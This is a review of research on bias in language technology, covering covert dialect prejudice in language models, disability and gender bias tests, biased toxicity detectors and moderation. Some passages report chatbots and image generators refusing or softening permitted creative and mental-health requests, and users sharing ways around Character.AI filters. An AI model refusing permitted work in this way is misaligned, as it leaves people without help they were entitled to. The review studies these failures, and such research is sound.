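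Sociolinguists have a method for finding attitudes that people do not state. In a matched guise experiment, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this to text and called it matched guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" for "I be". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The score for an adjective is the average log probability ratio over all the pairs:

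q = average of ln( P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after one tweet and 0.002 after its translation, that pair contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The prompt never mentions race, and the meaning stays the same, so the difference must come from the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two versions gave broadly similar results.

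Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives 12 language models associated with African American English. The adjectives came from studies in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. Psychologists ran these studies three times between the 1930s and the 1960s, and others repeated them in 2012. The answers about African Americans became more favourable over time. The adjectives that the models associated most with African American English matched the 1933 answers most closely, and were on average even more negative than those answers. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 shared "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" with the 1933 list.

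When the prompt used the word "Black" instead, the associations were much more positive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the top adjectives for Black people were positive, while all those for speakers of African American English were negative. A test that only names racial groups would not have detected the negative associations in these two models.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes by making the overt ones more favourable. Larger models also showed more covert prejudice than smaller ones, although they were better at processing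 the dialect.

One possible reason is that the training feedback favours standard English. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally give higher scores to answers in the mainstream English of white Americans, even when the user writes in African American English.

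### Hypothetical jobs and hypothetical trials

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models' decisions by having them match speakers to occupations. The jobs most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the least associated. The strength of the association explained about a fifth of the variation in how prestigious Americans consider the jobs.

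In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence language models received was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with any crime. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

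Hofmann and colleagues describe these results as evidence of "substantial allocational harms", although the experiment involved no real applicants or defendants. They deliberately left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. No court would convict someone because of an unrelated tweet, and a judge who had actual evidence might give dialect much less weight. The experiment therefore shows that dialect can change a model's decision, but it is a poor guide to how often it would. The most plausible route to real harm that Hofmann and colleagues mention is software that screens applicants' social media posts.

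### Repeating the dialect test

Hofmann and colleagues considered whether the models were biased against non-standard writing of any kind. Their tests with Appalachian English and error-filled text suggested that this could not adequately explain the stereotypes, but a later experiment makes that explanation harder to dismiss.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to housing. They gave ten models 260 messages in four varieties of English and measured how likely the models were to use particular adjectives for a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after African American English, about 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, and less likely after standard Nigerian English. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than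 the effects of trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue, which Abdullah and Orji tested for comparison.

The more unfamiliar a variety was to the models, the more negative the adjectives were (r = 0.92), although there were only four varieties to compare. For a roommate who wrote in Pidgin, the models raised the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. But unfamiliarity does not easily explain why "foreign" rose most for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin, or why "corrupt", which matches a common prejudice about Nigerians, rose most for a tenant. Although two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, a language model wrote them, so they may exaggerate the features that models already associate with Nigerian speech.

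In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three again rated the standard English versions higher on nearly every positive trait and lower on the negative ones. The gap was moderate for articulateness (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations) and negligible for determination. When a model saw both versions of a tweet together, the gaps mostly grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

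Kondapally and colleagues point out that employers who rank candidates also compare them side by side. But a model that has to rate two versions of one tweet has little except dialect to tell them apart, while job applicants differ in many other ways. The side-by-side result is therefore probably an upper estimate.

They also tried to correct the problem by training a Llama model to give both versions the same ratings. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the training reduced the gap for half the traits and increased it for several others.

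The contrast between polite overt stereotypes and hostile covert ones has held up less well than the dialect effect. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probing and found that every model's overt stereotypes of African Americans were negative too. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased bias in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contrary to the result of Hofmann and colleagues. But the prompts in that earlier study named the race rather than the dialect, and developers who trained a model to be careful with the word "Black" may never have considered dialect labels.

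### Praise as a form of ableism

Scholars of disability have long argued that admiration can be demeaning. A colleague who calls a blind teacher an inspiration for turning up to work says something kind but also reveals low expectations, which software designed to detect insults will miss.

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by having six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. The candidate might be blind, be autistic or have cerebral palsy, and some profiles added a gender, a nationality or a caste. The castes were Brahmin, historically a privileged group in India, and Dalit, historically confined to stigmatised work. The models wrote 2,820 conversations based on 47 profiles.

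They looked for eight harms in each conversation. Five are specific to disability, such as treating the candidate as dependent, or presenting technology as a way to overcome a defect. The other three can affect any marginalised group:

| Harm | Meaning | What a model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiration porn | Admiring someone for their identity and not their qualifications | The candidate's background "could be inspiring for students" |
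| Superhumanisation | Crediting someone with extraordinary abilities because of their identity | An autistic developer might be someone "who writes bug-free code" |
| Tokenism | Valuing someone mainly for the employer's diversity goals | A disabled hire could "significantly enhance our company's diversity" |

At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. When a disabled candidate also had a marginalised gender or caste, the last three harms increased by 10% to 51% on average, compared with 6% for men and Brahmins. Commercial tools for detecting toxic text flagged none of the conversations.

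The 99.7% is less informative than it sounds, because the same labels applied to 43.3% of conversations about a candidate with no stated identity, so they must partly pick up ordinary hiring talk. Phutane and colleagues also report that some harms were up to 58 times as common for disabled candidates. That figure probably rests on a single conversation about the candidate with no stated identity, since there were only 60 of those and a share cannot exceed 100%. The five disability harms appeared in nearly every conversation that mentioned a disability, so the experiment could not show whether gender or caste made them worse.

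Four experts with disabilities helped refine the label definitions, and three of the researchers labelled practice batches until their agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 then labelled most of the conversations and matched the human labels fairly well on a set held back for checking.

Some of the definitions are open to argument. One model wrote that with the right tools, disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", and Phutane and colleagues count this as technoableism because it measures the candidate against a non-disabled standard. A blind applicant might dislike the comparison but still want the managers to discuss screen readers before her first day. The prompt also mentioned the disability and gave the model little else to discuss apart from age and experience. The experiment did not measure whether the harmful talk made the fictional managers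 less likely to hire anyone.

Phutane and colleagues list "transgender" as an alternative to "man" and "woman", although many transgender people are men or women. A test based on disability theory can therefore repeat the kind of simplification that Hafner and colleagues set out to expose.

### Has safety training reduced sexism or moved it?

If toxicity detectors miss condescending praise, toxicity scores could fall when prejudice has only become more polite. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, argue that this has happened with OpenAI's models. They collected 450,000 completions from 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, using openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", and matching openings for men and for people in general. They then used a program to sort the completions into topics.

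Fifteen topics in the older models centred on rape, mostly in text about women, and there were none from GPT-4 onwards. This is the most obvious change, and it is an improvement, but Wyer and colleagues contend that discrimination took other forms. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the variety of topics in text about women fell from 91% to 58% of the variety in text about men. In GPT-5, 701 of 10,000 completions about men mentioned breast cancer, while none of the 10,000 about women did. Three toxicity and bias classifiers did not flag the breast cancer texts. Wyer and colleagues describe the breast cancer result as erasing a women's illness from text about women and call the general pattern "harm laundering".

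The breast cancer result has a simpler explanation. People rarely say that women can get breast cancer because everybody knows it, but "men can get breast cancer" is a common headline because it surprises readers. A model that completes "Men can" with the surprising fact is reproducing an ordinary habit of conversation. A better test of erasure would be to ask GPT-5 about women's health and check what its answers leave out.

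Wyer and colleagues' own check against human judgment also counts against part of their claim. People labelled 62 completions that one classifier had flagged as sexist and another had not, without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged 77% of the GPT-2 texts and 69% of the GPT-3 texts demeaning or stereotyping, but none of the GPT-4 texts and 8% of the GPT-5 texts. The researchers reply that the remaining harm lies in a pattern across thousands of texts, which nobody can see in a single one. That is reasonable for breast cancer, but it does not support their suggestion that open insults turned into subtle ones, because subtle insults should be visible in individual texts.

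It is hard to imagine how some of their other evidence could have counted against their argument. From GPT-4 onwards, text about women was more positive than text about men, which they interpret as over-correction. GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men, and they interpret this as laundering too, although declining to finish "Why are women so" seems sensible. They do say what would have changed their minds: more positive text together with more credibility for women, a wider range of identities and better agreement between classifiers. But they acknowledge that their measure of credibility scored nearly everything close to the maximum, so it was unlikely to produce evidence against them.

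They also concede that they cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of other changes between models, including changes to the training data and the filters around the system. This experiment and the one on disability strongly support the conclusion that a low toxicity score does not rule out unequal treatment. The claim that discrimination was "transformed rather than reduced" is not well supported, because much of the explicit abuse disappeared and the labellers found little in its place.

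When given two-word prompts such as "Women can", GPT-5 mentioned men in text about women more often than it mentioned women in text about men, by 41 percentage points. The difference fell to 9 points when the researchers added some context to the prompt. People who use a chatbot nearly always provide more context than two words, so the text they get may be less lopsided than the text in this experiment.

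## What deployed systems do to speakers and users

To establish what happens to people who use language technology, researchers have to examine the data behind real systems, the posts those systems flag and how people use the systems. Experiments with fictional job candidates or two-word prompts cannot show this. Social media moderation has one of the longest research records, because platforms have filtered posts automatically for years and researchers could easily collect tweets.

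### Toxicity detection and African American English

A toxicity detector estimates how likely readers are to find a post offensive. In 2019, Perspective API, a widely used detector from Google's parent company, gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and traces the problem to the training data.

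Researchers trained one classifier on about 25,000 tweets and another on about 100,000, all labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned which words are typical of American neighbourhoods with many Black or many white residents. Among tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second classifier wrongly called 26.0% and 4.5% abusive, respectively.

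Overall accuracy would have hidden this. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it seemed to work better for the group it treated worse. Both results can be true only if crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive. A classifier that labels nearly all such tweets offensive will then usually match the crowdworkers' labels. The second classifier also marked as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

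In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used, and tested the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in one dialect or the other.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Share of Black-aligned tweets | Share of white-aligned tweets |
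|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers, about half of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| A team of researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Even the classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. This suggests that a political commitment to feminism is not enough for fair labelling, since an activist may know a lot about sexism but little about the dialect used in Black-aligned tweets.

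Some of the gap comes from differences in vocabulary. One spelling of the n-word, which African Americans often use in a friendly way, appeared fifteen times as often in the Black-aligned tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the American crowdworkers' labels classified 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech, reversing the overall pattern. Most of the other gaps shrank but remained. Davidson and colleagues concede they cannot rule out real differences in how often the two sets of tweets were abusive, because nobody had labelled those tweets independently. The two studies also estimated dialect with the same program, so they are not fully separate evidence. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by using tweets from people who had stated their race, and their first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to classify African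 American authors' tweets as offensive.

### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues then tested whether more information would change the labels. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet and different workers in each of three conditions. Without extra information, workers judged that an African American English tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers named the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. When workers rated whether a tweet offended them personally, only the instruction about race made a significant difference.

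The experiment is good evidence that instructions affect labels, because the researchers controlled what each group of workers saw, but it is weaker evidence that the new labels are better. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. To find out which labels were right, the researchers would have needed ratings from people who speak the dialect.

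### Error rate or renewed stigma?

Blodgett and colleagues use African American English as the case study for their three recommendations. Several earlier papers had reported that programs for parsing sentences or identifying languages work less well on the dialect, and treated this only as a gap in performance. The two 2019 papers on toxicity were also motivated by the possibility that speakers would have posts removed, have less space online to use the dialect freely, or have to change how they write.

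Blodgett and colleagues think even this leaves out the main reason for concern. Many Americans regard African American English as bad English, although linguists have shown that it has consistent grammatical rules. Schools penalise its speakers, landlords turn them away, and courts misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A detector that labels the dialect offensive therefore repeats an old prejudice against people who already face discrimination for how they speak. They also retell a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on Siri's speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market".

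These two accounts of the harm can lead to different decisions. Suppose speakers learn which phrases get their posts removed and switch to standard English on the platform. The detector will then make fewer mistakes about them, but the burden on them will have grown. A company that tracked only errors would count this as progress. However, a company can measure an error rate every week, whereas Blodgett and colleagues do not measure how much a detector adds to the stigma. Other users rarely see a removed post, so the effect on public attitudes may be small compared with the effect on the person who wrote it.

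### Moderation by language models

Most of this evidence concerns a technology that platforms are now replacing. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will also lose a standard measure of toxicity, the subject of Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues' *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Platforms are turning to large language models, which can apply a policy written in ordinary English. Meta planned to use AI for more than 90% of its review of some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

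Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether this helps. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints that the new systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both could be true. If a group writes 5% of all posts, its error rate could double and the average would still fall by 13% if the error rate for everyone else fell by 19%. Outsiders mostly hear about errors that affect prominent users. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, an American protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida, all of which Meta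 blamed on errors in its systems.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how eight systems, four of them built for moderation, classify slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Each of the 300 test posts contained one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the community ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.30. For the n-word, only one system agreed with the community more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

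These figures probably overstate the problem for a platform today. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly for requests to chatbots, and the general-purpose models in the test date from 2024. The community members also assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, while WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard had only the text. A person with only the text would misjudge some of these posts too. But LlamaGuard's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", so flagging a friendly greeting is an error by its developers' standard as well as the community's.

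Revising a policy to protect reclaimed language can also make a model more lenient toward derogatory language. When Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more permissive without getting better at telling the two apart, though the larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests it may have improved slightly. The change would probably still let through more real insults, many of them aimed at the same people whose posts it protects.

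Speakers of other languages face the same trade-off. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless sentences that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software, which gives them an interest in finding that existing tools fail. However, the systems and test sentences are public, so other teams can check the result.

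### Blocklists

A blocklist is a simpler form of moderation, in which a program removes any text that contains a word on a list. Google's researchers used one to build C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. They dropped every page containing a word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Klein points out in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* that this also removed pages that criticised those words and pages by people who wanted to reclaim them.

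Jesse Dodge and colleagues measured the blocklist's effect in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). It removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in white-aligned English. They also grouped a sample of the removed pages by topic and found that only about 31% were in groups with mainly sexual content. Their dialect estimates came from the same kind of program as those in the two Twitter studies, and words on the blocklist may themselves have influenced the estimates. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

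The case for blocklists is that they are cheap and that the unfiltered web is worse. Klein accepts that C4 is less explicitly sexist and racist than the collection it came from. Developers cannot have people read billions of pages, and a more sophisticated filter may also be biased. Klein cites work by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues on the quality filter for GPT-3's training data, which favoured text associated with high social status. Still, developers can sample what a filter removes and check who wrote it, as Dodge and colleagues did, before deciding to keep the filter.

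Blocklists on a chatbot's output cause a related problem. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. In *Let's Talk About Race* (2018), Ari Schlesinger, Kenton O'Hara and Alex Taylor considered how chatbots should handle race. A blocklist will stop a chatbot from repeating a slur, but it will also make the chatbot change the subject when someone wants to talk about racism at work, because that person will use many of the blocked words. Schlesinger and colleagues connect this to how developers build chatbots, including the use of biased databases and language processing that relies more on a sentence's form than its meaning. They regard avoiding race as a failure and want chatbots that can discuss it. Their paper analyses the problem without testing how often users meet it. Current models can use context that a word list ignores,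 which should make blunt avoidance less common.

### Assistants with women's voices

Schlesinger and colleagues worried about the topics chatbots avoid, while UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019) focused more on how voice assistants respond to abuse. The title is the reply Apple's Siri used to give when a user called it a "bitch". Siri, Alexa and Cortana had women's voices by default in most markets. UNESCO argued that a female assistant that obeys every command and jokes when insulted teaches people to expect the same from women. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage sexist insults. Apple had already changed Siri's reply to "I don't know how to respond to that".

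Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser had tested such replies more systematically in *#MeToo Alexa* (2018). They sent various systems sexual comments, insults and demands, based on what users had said to the researchers' own chatbot, and classified the answers. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, and chatbots with hand-written rules often deflected. Systems that had learned their replies from data were often incoherent, but some of their replies could pass for flirting and others were aggressive. Even a system that Cercas Curry and Rieser had trained on "clean" data behaved this way. This is further evidence that removing bad language from training text does not determine how a chatbot behaves.

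In a 2019 follow-up study, crowdworkers rated the answers for appropriateness, and polite refusals did well with all groups. This helps designers choose a reply, but it does not establish that a refusal makes the user less abusive next time. UNESCO's larger claim, that habits learned on an assistant carry over to how people treat women, needs evidence about behavior away from the device, which neither study collected.

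### Too much sexual content and too little

UNESCO had in mind a submissive female assistant and a user giving orders. On Character.AI, where users create and share chatbots with personalities, these roles are often reversed. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI chatbots and analysed 2,468, made up of 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. They also analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit forums where users discuss the service.

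The descriptions of 63% of the popular chatbots set up an intimate relationship with the user. Of the descriptions that gave a gender, 87% included a male character. About a quarter of the popular descriptions involved unequal power, usually with the character above the user, as in a story about a chief executive and his assistant. Another 22% involved violence or abuse, and 8% featured the mafia or other organised crime.

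Some users complained of too much sexual content. One wanted a slow romance, but the chatbot proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others found that characters started to flirt during role-play about parents and children, and one posted a chatbot's description of sexual coercion with a warning for other survivors. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Users wrote that filters interrupted scenes because of cuddling or kissing, while chatbots could still say degrading things about gender or disability. Some shared ways to get around the filters.

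No single filter, stricter or looser, can satisfy both groups. Bardzell's quality of embodiment treats sexuality and pleasure as legitimate concerns of design, which is a reason to take the second complaint as seriously as the first. Kieserman and colleagues suggest optional tags and content warnings, like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, so that users can choose what they see. Tags and warnings would help with characters intended to be sexual, but less with a fictional parent who unexpectedly begins to flirt. They also would not settle what to offer minors. Of the popular descriptions that gave an age, 21% included a character aged 13 to 17, and many stories took place in schools. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18.

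A laboratory test would probably have missed much of this. Researchers writing prompts to check for sexist answers would have no reason to test for a badly timed marriage proposal unless they knew that people were trying to write slow romances. The study also found a chatbot described as a paedophile, which had got past a keyword filter and was still online months after the researchers reported it.

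Causes are much harder to establish this way. Users blamed the filters for making characters dull and forgetful, but the company may have changed the underlying model at the same time, or the novelty may have worn off. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that gave some users the new filter and left others with the old one, which normally only the company can run. Kieserman and colleagues also could see only the conversations that users chose to post. The descriptions record what creators wanted from a chatbot, and Reddit attracts people with complaints. This evidence cannot show whether mafia romances make readers more tolerant of controlling partners or are as harmless as most romance novels.

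### Abuse of assistants, for women's sake or the model's

UNESCO's case against abusing assistants rests on the assistant seeming like a woman and on the abuse affecting how people treat real women, not on the assistant having feelings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since given a different reason. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status, which would mean that their interests matter for their own sake. The ban took effect in November and covers only extreme cases, so users can still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

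These two reasons cover different behaviour. If a million people each make one sexist joke to a female-voiced assistant, UNESCO has grounds for concern about the combined effect, but no single user has broken Anthropic's rule. If one person spends hours tormenting a chatbot with no gender, Anthropic's rule may apply, but the feminist argument barely applies. A company could address much of the feminist concern by giving the assistant a neutral voice, but that would not help a model that could suffer.

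Both arguments rest on uncertain assumptions. Even a small chance that the models can be harmed may be enough to justify Anthropic's rule, because the rule barely affects ordinary users. The feminist recommendation would require more of companies, which would have to change voices that many customers are used to, but researchers could test its main assumption with ordinary methods. They could randomly assign people to assistants that either object to insults or laugh them off, then compare how the two groups treat women at work.

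## What affected people report

Researchers can ask people directly what a system did to them or what they expect it to do. Their answers can cover things missing from tweets and Reddit posts, which contain only what people chose to publish, and from benchmarks, which cover only the cases their makers thought of. The studies here used surveys, interviews, focus groups and workshops, and most had fewer than a hundred participants.

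### Names and pronouns that software misreads

Most tests of gender bias compare men with women, so they cannot show how software treats anyone else. For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people recruited through social media and mailing lists. Respondents tried programs for finding names in a text, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and translating. The researchers then asked, without suggesting examples, whether each kind of program could harm non-binary people.

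At least 84% of respondents said yes for each task. The name-finder did not recognise "A Boyd" as a person, which matters because some non-binary people choose a single letter or an ordinary noun as their name. Another passage described Alice Smith, who plays for a soccer team, and continued "They scored the most goals of any player". The pronoun program linked "they" to the team rather than to Smith.

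Respondents also described practical consequences, such as a résumé scanner rejecting an application because it finds no name on it. Many of these were predictions, since the survey asked what could happen. Respondents disagreed about how serious such consequences would be. For name-finders, 12.5% chose "No impact on lives" and 18.8% chose "Significantly hinders lives". All 19 respondents knew something about AI, 17 were white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Dev and colleagues regarded the survey mainly as a trial of their questions.

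### Polite stories that demean

In *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. A recruitment company found the participants, who received $450 each for about three hours. A moderator typed a request, such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task", into a chatbot based on Google's LaMDA model. Participants discussed the answer and then led the conversation themselves. Afterwards they rated conversations from other groups.

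Participants rarely called the chatbot's answers offensive or toxic, but they objected that the answers portrayed disabled people as passive, lonely or in need of fixing. In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair cannot cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys himself two new legs. Neither story contains an insult, but one wheelchair user compared them to his experience of strangers pushing his chair out of their way in grocery stores.

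The chatbot also got facts wrong. It wrote that a man could not play basketball because he was in a wheelchair, although wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport. Participants thought labels such as "toxic" were still necessary but suggested 33 others, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". Gadiraju and colleagues turned these suggestions into six questions for people who label chatbot output, such as how far a statement violates someone's autonomy.

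*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports similar complaints about image generators from 25 disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 190 people and several AI systems rated ableist comments. The systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, and the language models' explanations came across as judgmental.

As in the hiring experiment by Phutane and colleagues, the requests mentioned a disability and little else, so the groups could not learn how often the same stereotypes would appear when a blind user asked for something ordinary, such as a recipe.

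### Forced cheerfulness and blocked words

Safety rules can also create problems. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2025) gave queer artists in the United States unlimited access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for a five-week study. They recruited the artists through social media and personal contacts, and 13 stayed beyond the first week. The artists attended weekly one-hour workshops and made slides about their experiences, while the researchers logged their prompts.

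Several artists could not get the models to produce gloomy or harsh work. One asked for a picture of a tornado and got butterflies as well. "It was like you have to have hope," the artist said. Two others used GPT-4 to help write letters to artists whose work had been used to train the models, and found that it made their letters more positive. A benchmark that rewards positive language would give the changed letters a higher score.

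The models also refused or toned down sexual content. An artist who wanted homoerotic poetry said GPT-4 sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read", and it refused when he asked for something more explicit. Another artist tested whether it could write queer poetry and got lines about "hidden love", so she asked for a version without shame. DALL-E 3 rejected requests for a female sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, apparently because of bare breasts. Taylor and colleagues conclude that such restrictions can silence the people they are supposed to protect, and suggest letting users opt in to lighter moderation.

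DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts, or 19%. Most of the artists seemed to be testing the models' limits, so ordinary users would probably see fewer rejections. Taylor and colleagues also used a statistical model, in which the words "erotic" and "female" predicted rejection, while "safe" and "male" predicted acceptance. This fits what the artists said, but there were 2,088 candidate words and only 2,092 prompts, many of them repeats. The statistical model also linked "banana" to rejection more strongly than "kink", so its result for any single word is weak evidence.

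The artists found some uses for the models. Several wrote or edited cover letters with GPT-4, one debugged code, and a crochet artist made reference pictures with DALL-E 3. The polished style frustrated an artist who wanted distorted, glitchy images but suited another who needed sketches for clients.

### Refusal as a harm and as a remedy

Too much cheerfulness and unhelpful refusals also appear in *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025), a study of the psychological risks of chatbots. The researchers surveyed 283 people, nearly all through a commercial product-testing platform. Participants had to have lived experience of mental health problems and a previous bad psychological experience with a chatbot. From 290 incidents, they derived a taxonomy of 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 effects on users and 15 kinds of context.

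One participant felt that a chatbot's optimism dismissed their problem with a friend. Another asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot refused without properly explaining why. The context categories matter because the same words can affect people differently. For example, a chatbot gave diet plans to someone with an eating disorder, and those plans might have passed a test that scored only the text.

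In 51% of the incidents, participants said the effects had interfered with their daily activities. This percentage does not measure how often chatbots cause such problems, because the researchers included only people who had reported a bad experience. It also depends on participants' judgment of the cause, and some who were already anxious might have got worse without the chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then held three one-hour workshops with seven members of an advisory board on technology and mental health. The members wanted chatbots to respond with empathy and ask questions before offering solutions. One also wanted filters to ensure that chatbots "just don't engage" with requests for medical advice. In this study, refusal therefore appears both as a cause of harm and as a way to prevent it. A refusal that acknowledges the person's distress and directs them to accessible help would partly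 address both concerns. The researchers leave open whether a chatbot should answer medical questions at all.

### Who gets asked

Most of these participants lived in the United States. Phutane and Vashistha note in *Disability Across Cultures* that most research on online ableism also concerns Western audiences and models, although disabled people in India face particularly high levels of online hate.

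Studies elsewhere can leave people out too. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on interviews with people who worked in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers recruited through professional networks, required recent use of generative AI at work, and held the interviews in English. They acknowledge that they may have missed how people prompt in local languages. They did the fieldwork in 2023, so it provides little evidence of how current models perform.

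People may not notice some effects. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of engineering students in India, cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 118 people from India and the United States. AI writing suggestions helped the Indian participants' efficiency less than the US participants' and moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. A writer who found the suggestions convenient might never mention the change in style in an interview, but comparing texts can reveal it.

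*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-detection software on African American English. The researchers, two of whom are Black speakers of this stigmatised dialect, were prompted partly by their own experiences of being misclassified as aggressive. They limited the study to Los Angeles because the dialect varies with region, gender and migration, so a few speakers cannot represent everyone who uses it. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect, since doing so could seem friendly or mocking. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) examined reactions to models that use African American English or queer slang, and found that the effects depended heavily on context.

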